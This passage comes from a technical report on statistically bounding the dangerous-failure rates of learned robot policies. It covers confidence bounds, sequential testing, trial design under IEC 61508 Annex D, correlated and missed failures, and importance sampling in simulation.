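Allowing one failure is worth the extra test hours for a policy that is ten times better than it needs to be. For one that is only twice as good, a small increase in test hours is not enough. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the assessor would have to allow 12 failures in about 194 million hours. It is also unclear whether a company should keep testing, let alone deploy, a policy that has just driven a gripper into a dummy's hand.

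### The Clopper–Pearson bound

For a count of trials instead of hours, the corresponding calculation is the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α, summed over i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. With no failures the sum has a single term, and the formula reduces to 1 − α^(1/n). One dangerous failure in 50 trials gives a bound of 9.1%, compared with 5.8% for none.

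GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *CORE-RL*, use this bound in a procedure for accepting or rejecting policies that a buyer cannot inspect. They calculate how many trials would show a failure rate below 5% at 90% confidence:

| Failures observed | Trials needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 2 | 105 | 1.9% |
| 3 | 132 | 2.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

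The number of trials needed rises steeply as the observed rate nears the limit, because a policy that fails 4.4% of the time is hard to tell from one that fails 5% of the time. These requirements are modest by functional-safety standards. GS and colleagues also count a trial as failed if the robot misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget, so their rates are not dangerous-failure rates. They ran 10,000 simulated trials per setting. Even if none had failed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would have been 3 × 10⁻⁴ per trial.

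Vincent and colleagues prefer a tighter bound, obtained by adding a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes. It achieves its confidence level exactly and needs fewer trials, which makes it attractive for comparing policies on ordinary tasks. It is a poor choice for dangerous failures because, by their formula, one failure-free test in 20 would yield an upper bound of zero on the failure rate purely through the random draw.

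### Extending a test or starting it again

Every bound so far assumes that the assessor fixed the length of the test beforehand. In practice, assessors are strongly tempted to decide after seeing the results. Suppose an assessor plans a failure-free test of 30 million hours, sees one failure, and extends the test to the 47 million hours that the table gives for one failure. Each length is correct by itself, but the option to extend gives a policy exactly at the limit a second chance to pass, which raises its total chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. If the assessor is willing to extend the test up to three times, that chance rises to 10.8%.

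GS and colleagues suggest something close to this when they recommend adding trials only while a pass still looks feasible. The Clopper–Pearson bound needs a correction to be valid for that procedure. Vincent and colleagues advise writing down the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions before the first trial. They say that running trials until enough favourable outcomes appear breaks their assumptions.

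Restarting the count after a failure is worse, because an assessor who discards the failed run and starts again with the same policy is repeating a test that a borderline policy passes one time in 20. After 14 attempts, such a policy has a 51% chance of having passed at least once. The report would then show 30 million real failure-free hours but omit any earlier failures. A correct calculation includes the hours and failures from every attempt.

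Test hours from before a policy was retrained do not count directly toward the new version. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, start from the common requirement that developers remove every known fault, so a failure in testing leads to a change in the software. For nuclear protection software, Bishop and Povyakalo describe correcting the fault and retesting from scratch. Retesting from scratch is surely right for a neural network, since retraining on one bad scene can change the arm's motion in thousands of others.

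Even with a full retest after each failure, a developer gets repeated chances to pass by luck. If the retraining achieves nothing, one who goes through 14 rounds of failure, retraining and retest is in the same position as the assessor who restarted. The remedy is to divide the permitted error among all the tests in the series. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) gives each candidate policy its own error allowance, and requires that the candidate stay fixed during its test and never train on the test data. An assessor could allow 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second, 0.625% for the third, and so on, so that the total never exceeds 5%. To show a dangerous-failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the first three tests would have to run without failure for 37, 44 and 51 million hours respectively.

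### Tests that can stop at any time

Sequential testing lets the assessor watch the results as they arrive and stop when the evidence is sufficient. The idea goes back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s, and a simple version for hourly rates needs only one running score:

E = 0.1ᵏ × e^(0.9λT)

Here λ is the limit on the dangerous-failure rate, and T and k are the hours and dangerous failures so far. The score E measures how much better the results fit a failure rate of λ/10 than a rate of λ. It starts at 1, grows while the policy runs without a dangerous failure and drops by a factor of ten at each one. If the true rate is at or above λ, the chance that E reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the test continues. The assessor can therefore check E every day and declare a pass as soon as it reaches 20.

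For a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a failure-free test reaches a score of 20 after 33 million hours, which is 11% longer than the fixed test because the assessor is free to stop at any time. Each failure adds 26 million hours. A policy ten times as good as the limit will eventually pass, after 45 million hours on average, whereas the fixed zero-failure test would have rejected it a quarter of the time. A policy only twice as good may never pass, because its failures lower the score faster than its failure-free hours raise it. The assessor can tune the score for such a policy instead, but then even a failure-free test takes 60 million hours.

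The same principle gives upper bounds as well as pass marks. *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) defines a *confidence sequence* as a series of intervals, one after each new observation, that all contain the true value simultaneously with the stated confidence. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this property is equivalent to being valid at any single stopping time, even one chosen by looking at the data.

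Some confidence sequences are impractical for rare failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one whose margin shrinks roughly with the inverse square root of the number of trials, regardless of the observed failure rate. Under its formula, showing a rate below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence would take about 3.4 million failure-free trials, compared with 2,995 for the fixed test. An assessor needs a sequence designed for rates near zero, such as the score above.

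### Butler and Finelli's argument

Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in 1993 that statistical testing could not establish the reliability of life-critical software. Their main example is a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure in a ten-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of 10¹⁰ hours. Testing until the first failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with one copy, 11,415 years with 100 copies, and 114 years with 10,000. A failure-free test that demonstrated this rate at 95% confidence would take about three times as long.

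A developer could try to find and fix faults until the trend points to a low enough failure rate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as the experimenters removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. The trend also might not continue, and no feasible experiment could check whether it does.

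Redundancy does not remove the need for long tests, because redundant programs may not fail independently. A majority vote among three programs that each fail once in 10,000 hours would fail only 3 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour if their failures were independent. If the vote actually failed 10⁻⁵ times per hour, a year of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the assessor might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

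Bishop and Povyakalo work out what failure bound an assessor can claim without assuming that channels fail independently. Suppose two channels protect against the same hazard, either one is enough, and each passes 3,000 clean tests, giving each a bound of about 10⁻³ per demand. In the worst case, the channels fail on exactly the same demands, so the defensible bound for the pair is 3/6,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁴, rather than the 10⁻⁶ obtained by multiplying the two bounds. The same caution applies to multiplying a policy's demand rate by the failure probability of its protective stop.

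Statistical testing can still be useful for robot policies. Butler and Finelli's case concerns failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which they call ultrareliability, and the picking arm's targets for strikes and drops allow rates a hundred to a thousand times higher. Butler and Finelli also found an exception for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If each test in their example takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time is 1.14 million years for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 1.3 years for one input a day, and 16 days for one a month.

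### Sizewell B

The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England is an example of this exception. It shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong, which seldom happens. Bishop and Povyakalo report that the final version of the software went through 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim of no more than 10⁻³ failures per demand at 99% confidence. The zero-failure formula requires only 4,603.

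The target was modest because the reactor had other protection, including a hard-wired secondary system (Littlewood and Strigini, 2022, *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*). The conditions were also unusually favourable for statistical testing. Engineers normally reset such a system after a shutdown, so each demand starts from the same internal state. They know which events can cause a demand, such as a pump failure or a loss of coolant, and can estimate how often each occurs. The results are also easy to judge because every simulated emergency should end in a shutdown.

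The picking arm has few of these advantages. Its operational profile includes every arrangement of items and people in a warehouse, and whether a motion is dangerous depends on its force, speed and position. Five thousand picks take only 42 hours, but the per-pick target for strikes is about 1,200 times stricter than Sizewell B's per-demand target.

### Whether software can have a failure rate

Daniels and Tudor object to the entire approach. They argue that because software failures are systematic, the assumption of a constant failure probability is usually unwarranted. In one of their examples, a program runs perfectly 65,535 times, then fails on the next run because a counter overflows. In another, a program runs for 35,040 hours without failure, then fails the next day because it mishandles 29 February. They add that running a million copies for an hour each does not show that one copy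 will run for two hours.

In the mailing-list discussion *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Littlewood answered, as this report already has for policies, that the inputs arrive at random even though the software's response to each is fixed. Tudor (2015) replied there that the environment may well be random, but the software is not and therefore has no reliability of its own.

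Tudor is right that a program in isolation has no failure rate, but an assessor needs only the rate under a stated operational profile. Changing the profile can change the rate greatly. GS and colleagues tested one policy for a simulated walking robot that failed in 0.8% of 10,000 trials and passed their test comfortably. When they added random noise to its sensor readings, at the lower of the two levels they tried, the same policy failed in 92% of trials.

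The counter and leap-day examples mostly involve badly designed tests. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that the assessor must first define a trial, including its starting state, and then check that earlier trials cannot influence later ones. Resetting the memory before each trial solves the counter problem. The leap-day test omits relevant dates, which Littlewood and Strigini call a textbook mistake. Ladkin agrees with Daniels and Tudor, however, that an engineer cannot simply look up the hours in IEC 61508's table and assume that they apply.

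The point about a million copies carries more weight for robots because some of their faults develop slowly. Four hundred arms running continuously can accumulate 30,000 hours in just over three days, but this test wouldn't reveal failures caused by a camera that drifts out of alignment over a month. A claim about months of operation requires running at least some of the arms for months.

Daniels and Tudor propose instead writing better requirements and proving mathematically that the software meets them, with testing as support. They cite nearly 30 years in which no airliner was lost in passenger service because software developed to the aviation standard DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is itself an informal statistical argument. The approach offers little help with a learned policy because there is no complete specification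 to prove the network against. Nobody has written requirements that define where the arm should move for every camera image.

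## Running physical trials so that the statistics hold

The formulas for failure-free tests assume that every trial has the same chance of a dangerous failure and that no trial's outcome depends on another's. Physical robot trials seldom meet these assumptions unless designed to. Annex D of IEC 61508-7, the standard's guidance on statistical evidence for software, sets five conditions for a statistical test, and ordinary robot trials can break all of them.

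| Condition in Annex D | How robot trials break it |
|---|---|
| Test inputs have the same distribution as inputs in use | Engineers set out tidy bins of familiar items, with nobody reaching in |
| Test runs are independent | The same objects, operator and lighting recur in hundreds of trials |
| The test detects any failure that occurs | The camera misses a strike behind the bin |
| There are more than 100 cases | A thousand picks of ten objects may be worth little more than ten cases |
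| No failure occurs | The developer drops a bad trial from the record, or retrains and reports only the clean run |

A minimum of 100 cases is lenient, because 100 trials without a failure establish only that the failure rate is below 3%, at 95% confidence. The other conditions take far more work to meet.

### Criticism of Annex D

In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) call the annex's information "sparse and sometimes misleading" and set out to replace it. The annex's techniques are meant only for people competent in statistics, yet it contains less than a basic statistics course. Ladkin had also heard from assessors that many developers just want to enter their operating hours and read off a SIL.

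One such developer might have 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and want to claim SIL 3. Ladkin and Littlewood note that a single run of an operating system lasts from start-up to shutdown, so everything it receives in between counts as one input. Hardly any of these long sequences will occur twice. Ladkin and Littlewood see no practical way for the developer to show that future inputs will follow the same distribution as the logged ones.

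Their list of conditions is stricter than the annex's. The program's output must depend only on its input, each run must start from a known state, and the chance of failure must stay constant. The test must also detect failures that other failures hide, and no unnoticed factor in the surroundings may influence the result. In one assessment, a developer was sure that some software did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

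Many robot policies seem to fail the condition on outputs because they use recent images as well as the current one, or start each motion from random noise. The assessor can often meet the condition by treating a whole pick as one trial, with the image history and the noise as part of its input. Ladkin and Littlewood accept this approach for software that resets at the end of each cycle, so the arm's memory must be cleared between picks.

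The third edition of Part 7 is still in development. IEC lists a revised Annex D, with new wording, explanations and examples, among the edition's significant changes.

### Matching the test to the operational profile

Ladkin and Littlewood say that test inputs must have exactly the same distribution as the inputs in use, not just a similar one. Some critical software enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. Operating records will usually contain no examples of that combination. If a new installation occasionally sends it, the software will occasionally fail, even though the inputs otherwise match the records.

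Warehouse conditions vary, so a robot test cannot exactly match the conditions of use. The assessor can, however, calculate how far a mismatch could distort the estimated failure rate. Suppose people reach into the bin during 10% of picks in use but only 2% of picks in the test. In the worst case, every dangerous failure happens during those picks, and the test underestimates the failure rate by a factor of five. A test of 3,000 picks without a dangerous failure then supports an upper bound of 0.5% rather than 0.1%.

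If the test leaves out a situation, the assessor has to allow for the policy failing every time that situation arises. An untested situation that arises once in 100,000 picks adds 10⁻⁵ to the bound on the failure rate per pick, which is 12 times the target for strikes.

Operators who choose the scenes themselves will probably favour those that are quick to arrange. The best protection against this is to draw each scene at random from the written profile before anyone sets it up. The operator then builds the scene as drawn, however awkward it is, using a dummy wherever the profile calls for a person.

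Modest changes in conditions can reveal or hide a failure. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) tested policies that the Toyota Research Institute had trained on hundreds of tasks. When one policy was tested on turning a cup upside down in simulation, the robot never left its starting position in 89 of 200 trials. The team did not see this problem when it deliberately altered the test conditions.

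### Repeated objects and the effective sample size

Suppose the assessor tests the picking arm on 20 objects, 50 times each, and sees no dangerous failure in the 1,000 trials. If the trials were independent, the upper bound would be 0.3% per pick. But an arm that has held a bottle safely ten times will probably hold it safely the eleventh time, so each further trial with that bottle adds less information.

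The within-object correlation ρ measures how strongly the object determines the outcome. It is 0 if the object makes no difference and 1 if all trials with an object end the same way. With m trials per object, the *design effect* is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

and dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect for this test is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 1,000 trials are then worth about 170 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to 1.8%.

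| Objects | Trials per object | Total trials | Design effect | Effective sample size | Upper bound at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 5.9 | 170 | 1.8% |
| 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 501 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 714 | 0.42% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% |

Running a hundred times as many trials on the same 20 objects hardly increases the effective sample size, which can never exceed the number of objects divided by ρ, so adding objects helps far more. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on learned control of multi-fingered robot hands. Forty reported how many unfamiliar objects they used, and half of those used ten or fewer.

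The design effect was made for estimating rates, so applying it to a test with no failures is an approximation, but an example suggests that it works reasonably well here. Suppose 14% of objects are awkward, and the policy fails dangerously in 11% of picks with those objects and never with the rest. This gives a ρ of 0.1 and an overall failure rate of 1.5%. Fifty trials would almost certainly include an awkward object, but 20 objects chosen at random include none about 5% of the time.

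The assessor cannot measure ρ for dangerous failures if none have occurred. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, recommend estimating uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, runs or sites instead of single trials. This is good advice for success rates, but resampling a record with no failures always gives a failure rate of zero. The assessor could estimate ρ from harmless failures instead, though dangerous ones may cluster more strongly. If the object completely determined the outcome, the 1,000 trials would count as 20 independent trials, and the bound would be 13.9%.

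This correction applies only when the tested objects are a sample from a larger set. If the arm will only ever handle those 20 objects, in the proportions tested, there are no untested objects to account for. The same applies to operators, sites and individual arms.

### How optimistic the independence assumption can be

Trials can also affect one another in sequence. A fumbled pick may leave a jar balanced on the edge of the bin, which makes the next pick more dangerous. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model this with two numbers: the overall failure probability x, and the probability λ that a failure follows a failure. The chance of n clean trials is then

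(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals x, the trials are independent and the formula reduces to (1 − x)ⁿ. For rare failures, the number of clean trials needed grows by a factor of about 1/(1 − λ), which is also the average length of a run of failures. If failures come in runs that average ten trials, the test needs about ten times as many trials.

If λ is 1, every trial repeats the outcome of the first one. A system with a failure probability just above 10⁻⁴ then has a 99.99% chance of passing a test of any length.

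Salako and Zhao show that even a slight suspicion of positive correlation between trials can reduce the confidence that clean tests support. They imagined three assessors who held different views of a system's failure probability before testing. Each gave a 5% probability to positive correlation between tests and 5% to negative correlation. Salako and Zhao calculated the lowest confidence in a failure-probability bound of 10⁻⁴ consistent with those beliefs. As clean tests accumulated, this confidence stayed close to the usual result at first, then peaked and fell towards zero. The suspicion of negative correlation made no visible difference.

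A simplified calculation shows how a perfect record can reduce confidence. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that the trials are independent and the failure probability is 5 × 10⁻⁵. The assessor assigns the other 5% to the possibility that the trials are fully correlated and the failure probability is just above 10⁻⁴. After 10,000 clean trials, the assessor should be 92% sure of the favourable explanation, but after 100,000, only 11% sure. A policy with a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵ should have failed about five times by then, so a perfect record suggests a problem with the test, such as scenes that are too easy or a detector that doesn't work.

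This is a worst case, and their longer follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), describes when it does not apply. If the software might contain no faults, clean tests cannot undermine confidence in this way. For example, with a 70% prior probability of no faults and a 5% suspicion of positive correlation, confidence under their formula levels off at about 93%. That argument may suit a simple reactor protection system, but Salako and Zhao do not expect the machine-learning software in automated vehicles to be fault-free, and a learned robot policy is no more likely to be fault-free.

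In the vehicle example, a few isolated failures can eventually support more confidence than a perfect record, because they are evidence that the trials are not fully correlated. Without waiting for a real failure, an assessor can get some of the same reassurance by running a deliberately weakened policy through the same trials. This would show whether the scenes can cause dangerous failures and whether the detector records them.

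### Dangerous failures that nobody records

To correct for missed failures, the assessor divides the upper bound by d, the fraction of dangerous failures that the detector catches. To get evidence for d, the assessor could stage 50 strikes against a dummy and count how many the detector records. If it records all 50, and the assessor allows half of the 5% error for this check and half for the main test, d is at least 0.93 and the factor for the main test rises from 3.00 to 3.69. The bound after 30,000 clean hours then rises from 10⁻⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, and getting it back to 10⁻⁴ would take about 40,000 clean hours in total. The staged strikes must cover the different ways a strike can happen, including light contact and contact behind the bin, because 50 easy strikes in full view would make the estimate of d too high.

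Automatic scoring from video makes long tests practical, but Gao and colleagues warn that it cannot detect excessive force or help from an operator who is off camera. They describe one video judge, SuccessVQA, whose balanced accuracy on first-person video was 99% on its training data but 62% on test data, where guessing would give 50%. They recommend reporting missed failures and false alarms separately for each type of failure.

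Human scorers make mistakes as well. At the Toyota Research Institute, people who had not run the trials checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 physical trials. They disagreed with the original success label in 2.31% of the trials they checked, and with 6.25% of the answers to more detailed questions. Errors of this size hardly matter when a policy succeeds about half the time, but in the 3.6 million picks needed for the strike target, 2.31% would be about 83,000 disputed picks.

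### Interventions, exclusions and changes during the test

An operator who sees the gripper heading for a dummy's hand may press the stop button. This prevents the strike, so a record of final outcomes shows a clean trial. The safest rule is to count the trial as a dangerous failure unless other evidence, such as the arm's planned path, shows that the arm would have turned away. Counting one such trial in an otherwise clean test raises the upper bound on the failure rate by 58%, and counting three raises it to 2.6 times its original value.

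Someone similarly has to decide, for every trip of the protective stop, whether the arm was about to hit a person or the person had merely walked too close. This is because the strike target of 10⁻⁴ per hour limits how often the policy makes a motion that would hit someone without the stop.

Excluding trials can hide even more. Suppose the assessor runs 1,000 independent trials, excludes ten because of "technical problems", and sees no dangerous failure in the rest. The reported bound would be 0.3%. If all ten excluded trials were dangerous failures, it should have been 1.7%. It is fair to exclude a trial because a camera was already unplugged before it began, but not because a camera came loose when the arm hit something. The person who decides on exclusions should not know how the trial ended.

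Changing the criterion afterwards can alter the result just as much. Abuelsamen describes DexTrack, a method whose success rate on the same trials can differ by nearly 20 percentage points between two sets of thresholds. The rule for ending a trial matters too. The TRI LBM Team found that policies turned a mug upright more often on the physical robot than in simulation. The simulation had a fixed time limit, while a human operator decided when to end a physical trial. When the team applied the simulation's limit to the physical trials, the physical success rate was similarly low. An operator who ends trials as soon as they look bad will cut out some of the seconds that are most informative about dangerous failures.

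The policy's settings, as well as its learned weights, must also stay the same throughout the test. Gao and colleagues count a change in the control rate, or in how many past images the policy uses, as a change to the system under test. Some robots keep learning while they work. In one experiment they describe, at most ten minutes of practice on each task, together with a new correction layer, raised successes from 50 to 116 in 120 trials. An assessor can test the policy before or after such practice but cannot pool the two sets of trials to bound the failure rate of either version.

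Faults discovered after the test cause the same difficulty. After its evaluations, the TRI team found that it had scaled the pretraining data incorrectly, and it rightly reported the error alongside the results. A corrected policy would still need new trials to bound its dangerous-failure rate.

### Practices for comparing policies and for bounding a failure rate

Robotics researchers have improved their test methods, but mainly for comparing policies. In Abuelsamen's survey, 89 papers reported experiments on physical robots, and 19 of them did not give the number of trials. Among the 39 papers that gave a number for each task or condition, the most common number was ten. Ten trials without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of 26% on the failure rate.

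The Toyota study is much more careful. The team ran every policy 50 times under each set of conditions for each physical task, and used 200 trials in simulation. It grouped the physical trials into bundles, and within each bundle it ran every policy from the same starting condition, in random order. The operator did not know which policy was running. To reproduce the starting condition, the operator moved the objects until the live camera picture matched a reference image laid over it. Operators then answered yes-or-no questions about each trial, such as whether the robot had dropped an apple.

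These precautions make the comparison fair, because a change in lighting or an operator's preference is then unlikely to favour one policy consistently. They can also reduce the number of trials needed. Abuelsamen calculates that distinguishing success rates of 50% and 70% takes about 57 matched pairs, or 114 trials, compared with 186 unmatched trials. This assumes the two policies get different results in 30% of the pairs.

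A bound on one policy's failure rate requires test scenes that represent actual use. The TRI team made its tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, and stresses that the relative rates matter most. In simulation, it drew the standard starting conditions from the same distribution as the training data. Both choices make sense for comparing training methods, but the resulting absolute rates would not predict how often the robot fails in a particular warehouse.

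| Practice | Comparing policies | Bounding one policy's dangerous-failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Matched starting conditions | Very useful | Useful only if the conditions come from the operational profile |
| Random, interleaved order | Very useful | Of some use, if it spreads trials across days and lighting |
| Hiding which policy is running | Very useful | Little use with one policy, though scorers should not know what result the developer needs |
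| Tasks with success rates near 50% | Useful | Misleading unless use is equally hard |
| Criteria written beforehand | Essential | Essential |
| Scoring by other people | Useful | Essential, along with staged failures |
| Many different objects and sites | Useful for broad claims | Essential |
| Every trial and intervention on record | Useful | Essential |

The longer tests also need automation. Gao and colleagues describe AutoEval, a system that resets and scores trials by itself. It runs about 850 trials a day on one robot, with three human interventions in 24 hours. The picking arm would make 2,880 picks in a day of continuous work, so one robot would need 3.4 years to make the 3.6 million picks for the strike target. At AutoEval's pace, it would need nearly 12 years.

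### What the test report must contain

These corrections multiply. A thousand clean trials suggest a bound of 0.3%. If they used only 20 objects with a within-object correlation of 0.1, and the detector catches 90% of dangerous failures, the bound is 2%. One intervention that might have prevented a strike raises it to about 3%, ten times the original figure. Another assessor can check such a calculation only if the test report includes:

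- the exact version of the policy, the robot's hardware and settings, and anything the policy remembers or learns between trials
- the definition of each dangerous failure, with the date on which the assessor fixed it
- the operational profile, the method for drawing scenes from it, and any differences between the scenes drawn and those the operators built
- the planned length of the test, the rule for stopping it, and the results of all earlier attempts, including those with previous versions
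- every trial in order, with its duration and outcome, including excluded trials and the reason for each exclusion
- every operator intervention and protective stop, with the decision on whether it counts as a dangerous failure
- the number of trials with each object, arm, site and operator, and the correlation that the assessor assumed
- who or what scored the trials, and how many staged failures of each type they detected
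- the confidence level and the full calculation of the bound, with each correction shown separately

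## Estimating rare failures in simulation with importance sampling

One physical arm would need 3.4 years to make the 3.6 million picks for the strike target, but a data centre can run thousands of simulated arms at once. The assessor can also put a simulated hand in the bin as often as the test requires without hurting anyone. Even so, plain simulation, which draws every scene from the operational profile and counts the failures, takes a great deal of computation when failures are rare.

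If the policy fails dangerously in a fraction μ of picks, N plain runs estimate μ with a relative standard error of about 1/√(Nμ). Owen (2018) calculates in *Monte Carlo* that a 10% error therefore takes about 100/μ runs. That is 10⁸ runs for a rate of 10⁻⁶ and 10¹¹ for a rate of 10⁻⁹. Showing only that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ takes 3 million failure-free runs, but estimating it with a 10% error requires about 100 failures.

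If each simulated pick takes 30 seconds of processor time, 10⁸ picks will occupy 1,000 processors for five weeks. Estimating a rate equal to the hazardous-handover target, 8.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per pick, would take the same processors 114 years.

### Weighting the runs

Importance sampling reduces this cost by simulating dangerous situations more often than they occur in use. Let p(x) be the probability of scene x in the operational profile, and let f(x) be 1 if the policy fails dangerously in that scene and 0 if it does not. The failure rate is then

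μ = Σ p(x) f(x), summed over all scenes

The assessor chooses a second distribution q(x), called the proposal, and draws the test scenes from that instead. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

μ = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is the average of w(x) f(x) over scenes drawn from q, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is the weight of the scene. With N runs, the estimate is

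(1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)

A scene that is 50 times as common in the test as in use has a weight of 1/50, so a failure there counts as 1/50 of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the test has some chance of including every scene that can occur in use and cause a failure.

Suppose a hand is in the bin during 1% of picks, the policy strikes it in one in 1,000 of those picks, and no strikes happen otherwise. The true rate is 10⁻⁵ strikes per pick, so the assessor can expect one strike in 100,000 plain runs and could easily see none or three. If the assessor instead puts a hand in the bin in half of the runs, each run with a hand has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each run without one has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The 100,000 runs should then produce about 50 strikes, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.02/100,000 = 10⁻⁵. The relative error is about 14%, and plain simulation would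 need 5 million runs to match it.

Putting a hand in the bin in every run would reduce the error to 10%. But if the arm could also hit the shoulder of someone standing beside the bin, this test would never show it.

### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal draws only scenes in which the policy fails, in proportion to how often they occur in use. It is q(x) = p(x) f(x)/μ, so every run has weight μ, and a single run gives the exact failure rate. Owen calls this proposal "perfect, but unattainable". To use it, the assessor would already have to know the failure rate and every scene that causes a failure.

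Practical methods therefore use early runs to learn roughly where the failures are. One approach fits a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts the simulator's results, and samples where it predicts failure. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) aims to use hundreds of runs of a computationally intensive simulator instead of the usual thousands. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) uses a surrogate similarly and bases its weights on a model of how likely each situation is in operation.

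### Defensive mixtures

A learned proposal can be wrong, and the error is most damaging where the proposal makes a scene much rarer than it is in use. If the policy fails in such a scene, the weight can be enormous. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed drawing some of the runs from the ordinary profile:

q(x) = α s(x) + (1 − α) p(x)

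Here s(x) is the targeted distribution and α is its share of the runs. Since q(x) is never less than (1 − α) p(x), no weight can exceed W_max = 1/(1 − α). The half-and-half test of the picking arm is already such a mixture, with 50.5% of its runs from the ordinary profile and a W_max of 1.98.

The mixture also limits how much a bad search can increase the variance. A formula in Owen implies that if half the runs come from the ordinary profile, the variance for a rare failure is at most about twice that of plain simulation with the same number of runs. However, a mixture can do worse than an excellent proposal used alone.

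### A bound for weighted runs

The Clopper–Pearson bound cannot be used here because it needs trials that each count as 0 or 1. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound that allows for weights. With confidence 1 − β, the true failure rate is at most

Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7 W_max ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

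where Z̄ is the weighted estimate and V is the sample variance of the weighted outcomes. (The paper's statement of the theorem puts the last term under the square root, but the proof gives the form shown here.)

Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on two simulated systems. For each, they started with a set of conditions that might be considered safe based on a simplified model, and used a surrogate to find where a more realistic model failed. The first system was a car braking behind another car. The safe set was based on the car braking at 8 m/s², but the simulated car could brake at only 3 m/s². It collided from 0.845% of starting conditions, nearly all in a small region at the edge of the set. The gap between the weighted bound and this rate shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, while the gap for the bound from plain counting shrank in proportion to 1/√N.

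The second system was a quadrotor drone that had to stay within a range of heights. Its true failure rate was about 0.0137. With a million runs and 99.9999% confidence, the weighted method gave a bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain counting. Only 15% of the runs came from the targeted distribution, because the surrogate had missed some failures.

These failure rates are around 1%, and a plain test of a million runs would have included more than 13,000 failures of the drone. The bound is much less useful when failures are rare. If no weighted run fails, the first two terms are zero, and at 95% confidence the third is about

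8.6 × W_max / N

The weighted bound is always worse than the 3/N from plain testing, because W_max is at least 1 in a defensive mixture. With half the runs targeted, it is 17/N.

Observing some failures doesn't immediately solve the problem. The table below compares 95% bounds for the picking arm, whose true rate is 10⁻⁵, assuming each test produces the expected number of strikes.

| Runs | Strikes in plain simulation | Plain bound | Strikes in weighted simulation | Weighted bound |
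|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 50 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 million | 10 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 500 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 million | 100 | 1.18 × 10⁻⁵ | 5,000 | 1.21 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 1.05 × 10⁻⁵ | 50,000 | 1.03 × 10⁻⁵ |

At 100,000 runs, the weighted *estimate* is far more precise than the plain one, but the weighted *bound* is nearly four times worse. The weighted bound becomes better than the plain bound only after about 15 million runs, by which point plain simulation would have produced about 150 strikes.

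A tighter formula would help only up to a point. If the targeted runs never reach some kind of failure, only the N/W_max ordinary runs can reveal it, so the best bound the assessor can place on it is 3 × W_max/N. Without further assumptions, therefore, weighting cannot show a lower failure rate than the same number of plain runs without a failure.

The assessor can overcome this limit by showing where failures are impossible. If the assessor could prove that strikes happen only with a hand in the bin, every run could include a hand and have a weight of 0.01. A test of 100,000 runs with 100 strikes would then give a bound of 1.18 × 10⁻⁵, the same as 10 million plain runs with 100 strikes. A geometric argument about the arm's reach might provide part of such a proof.

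### Weighted tests of a walking robot and an arm

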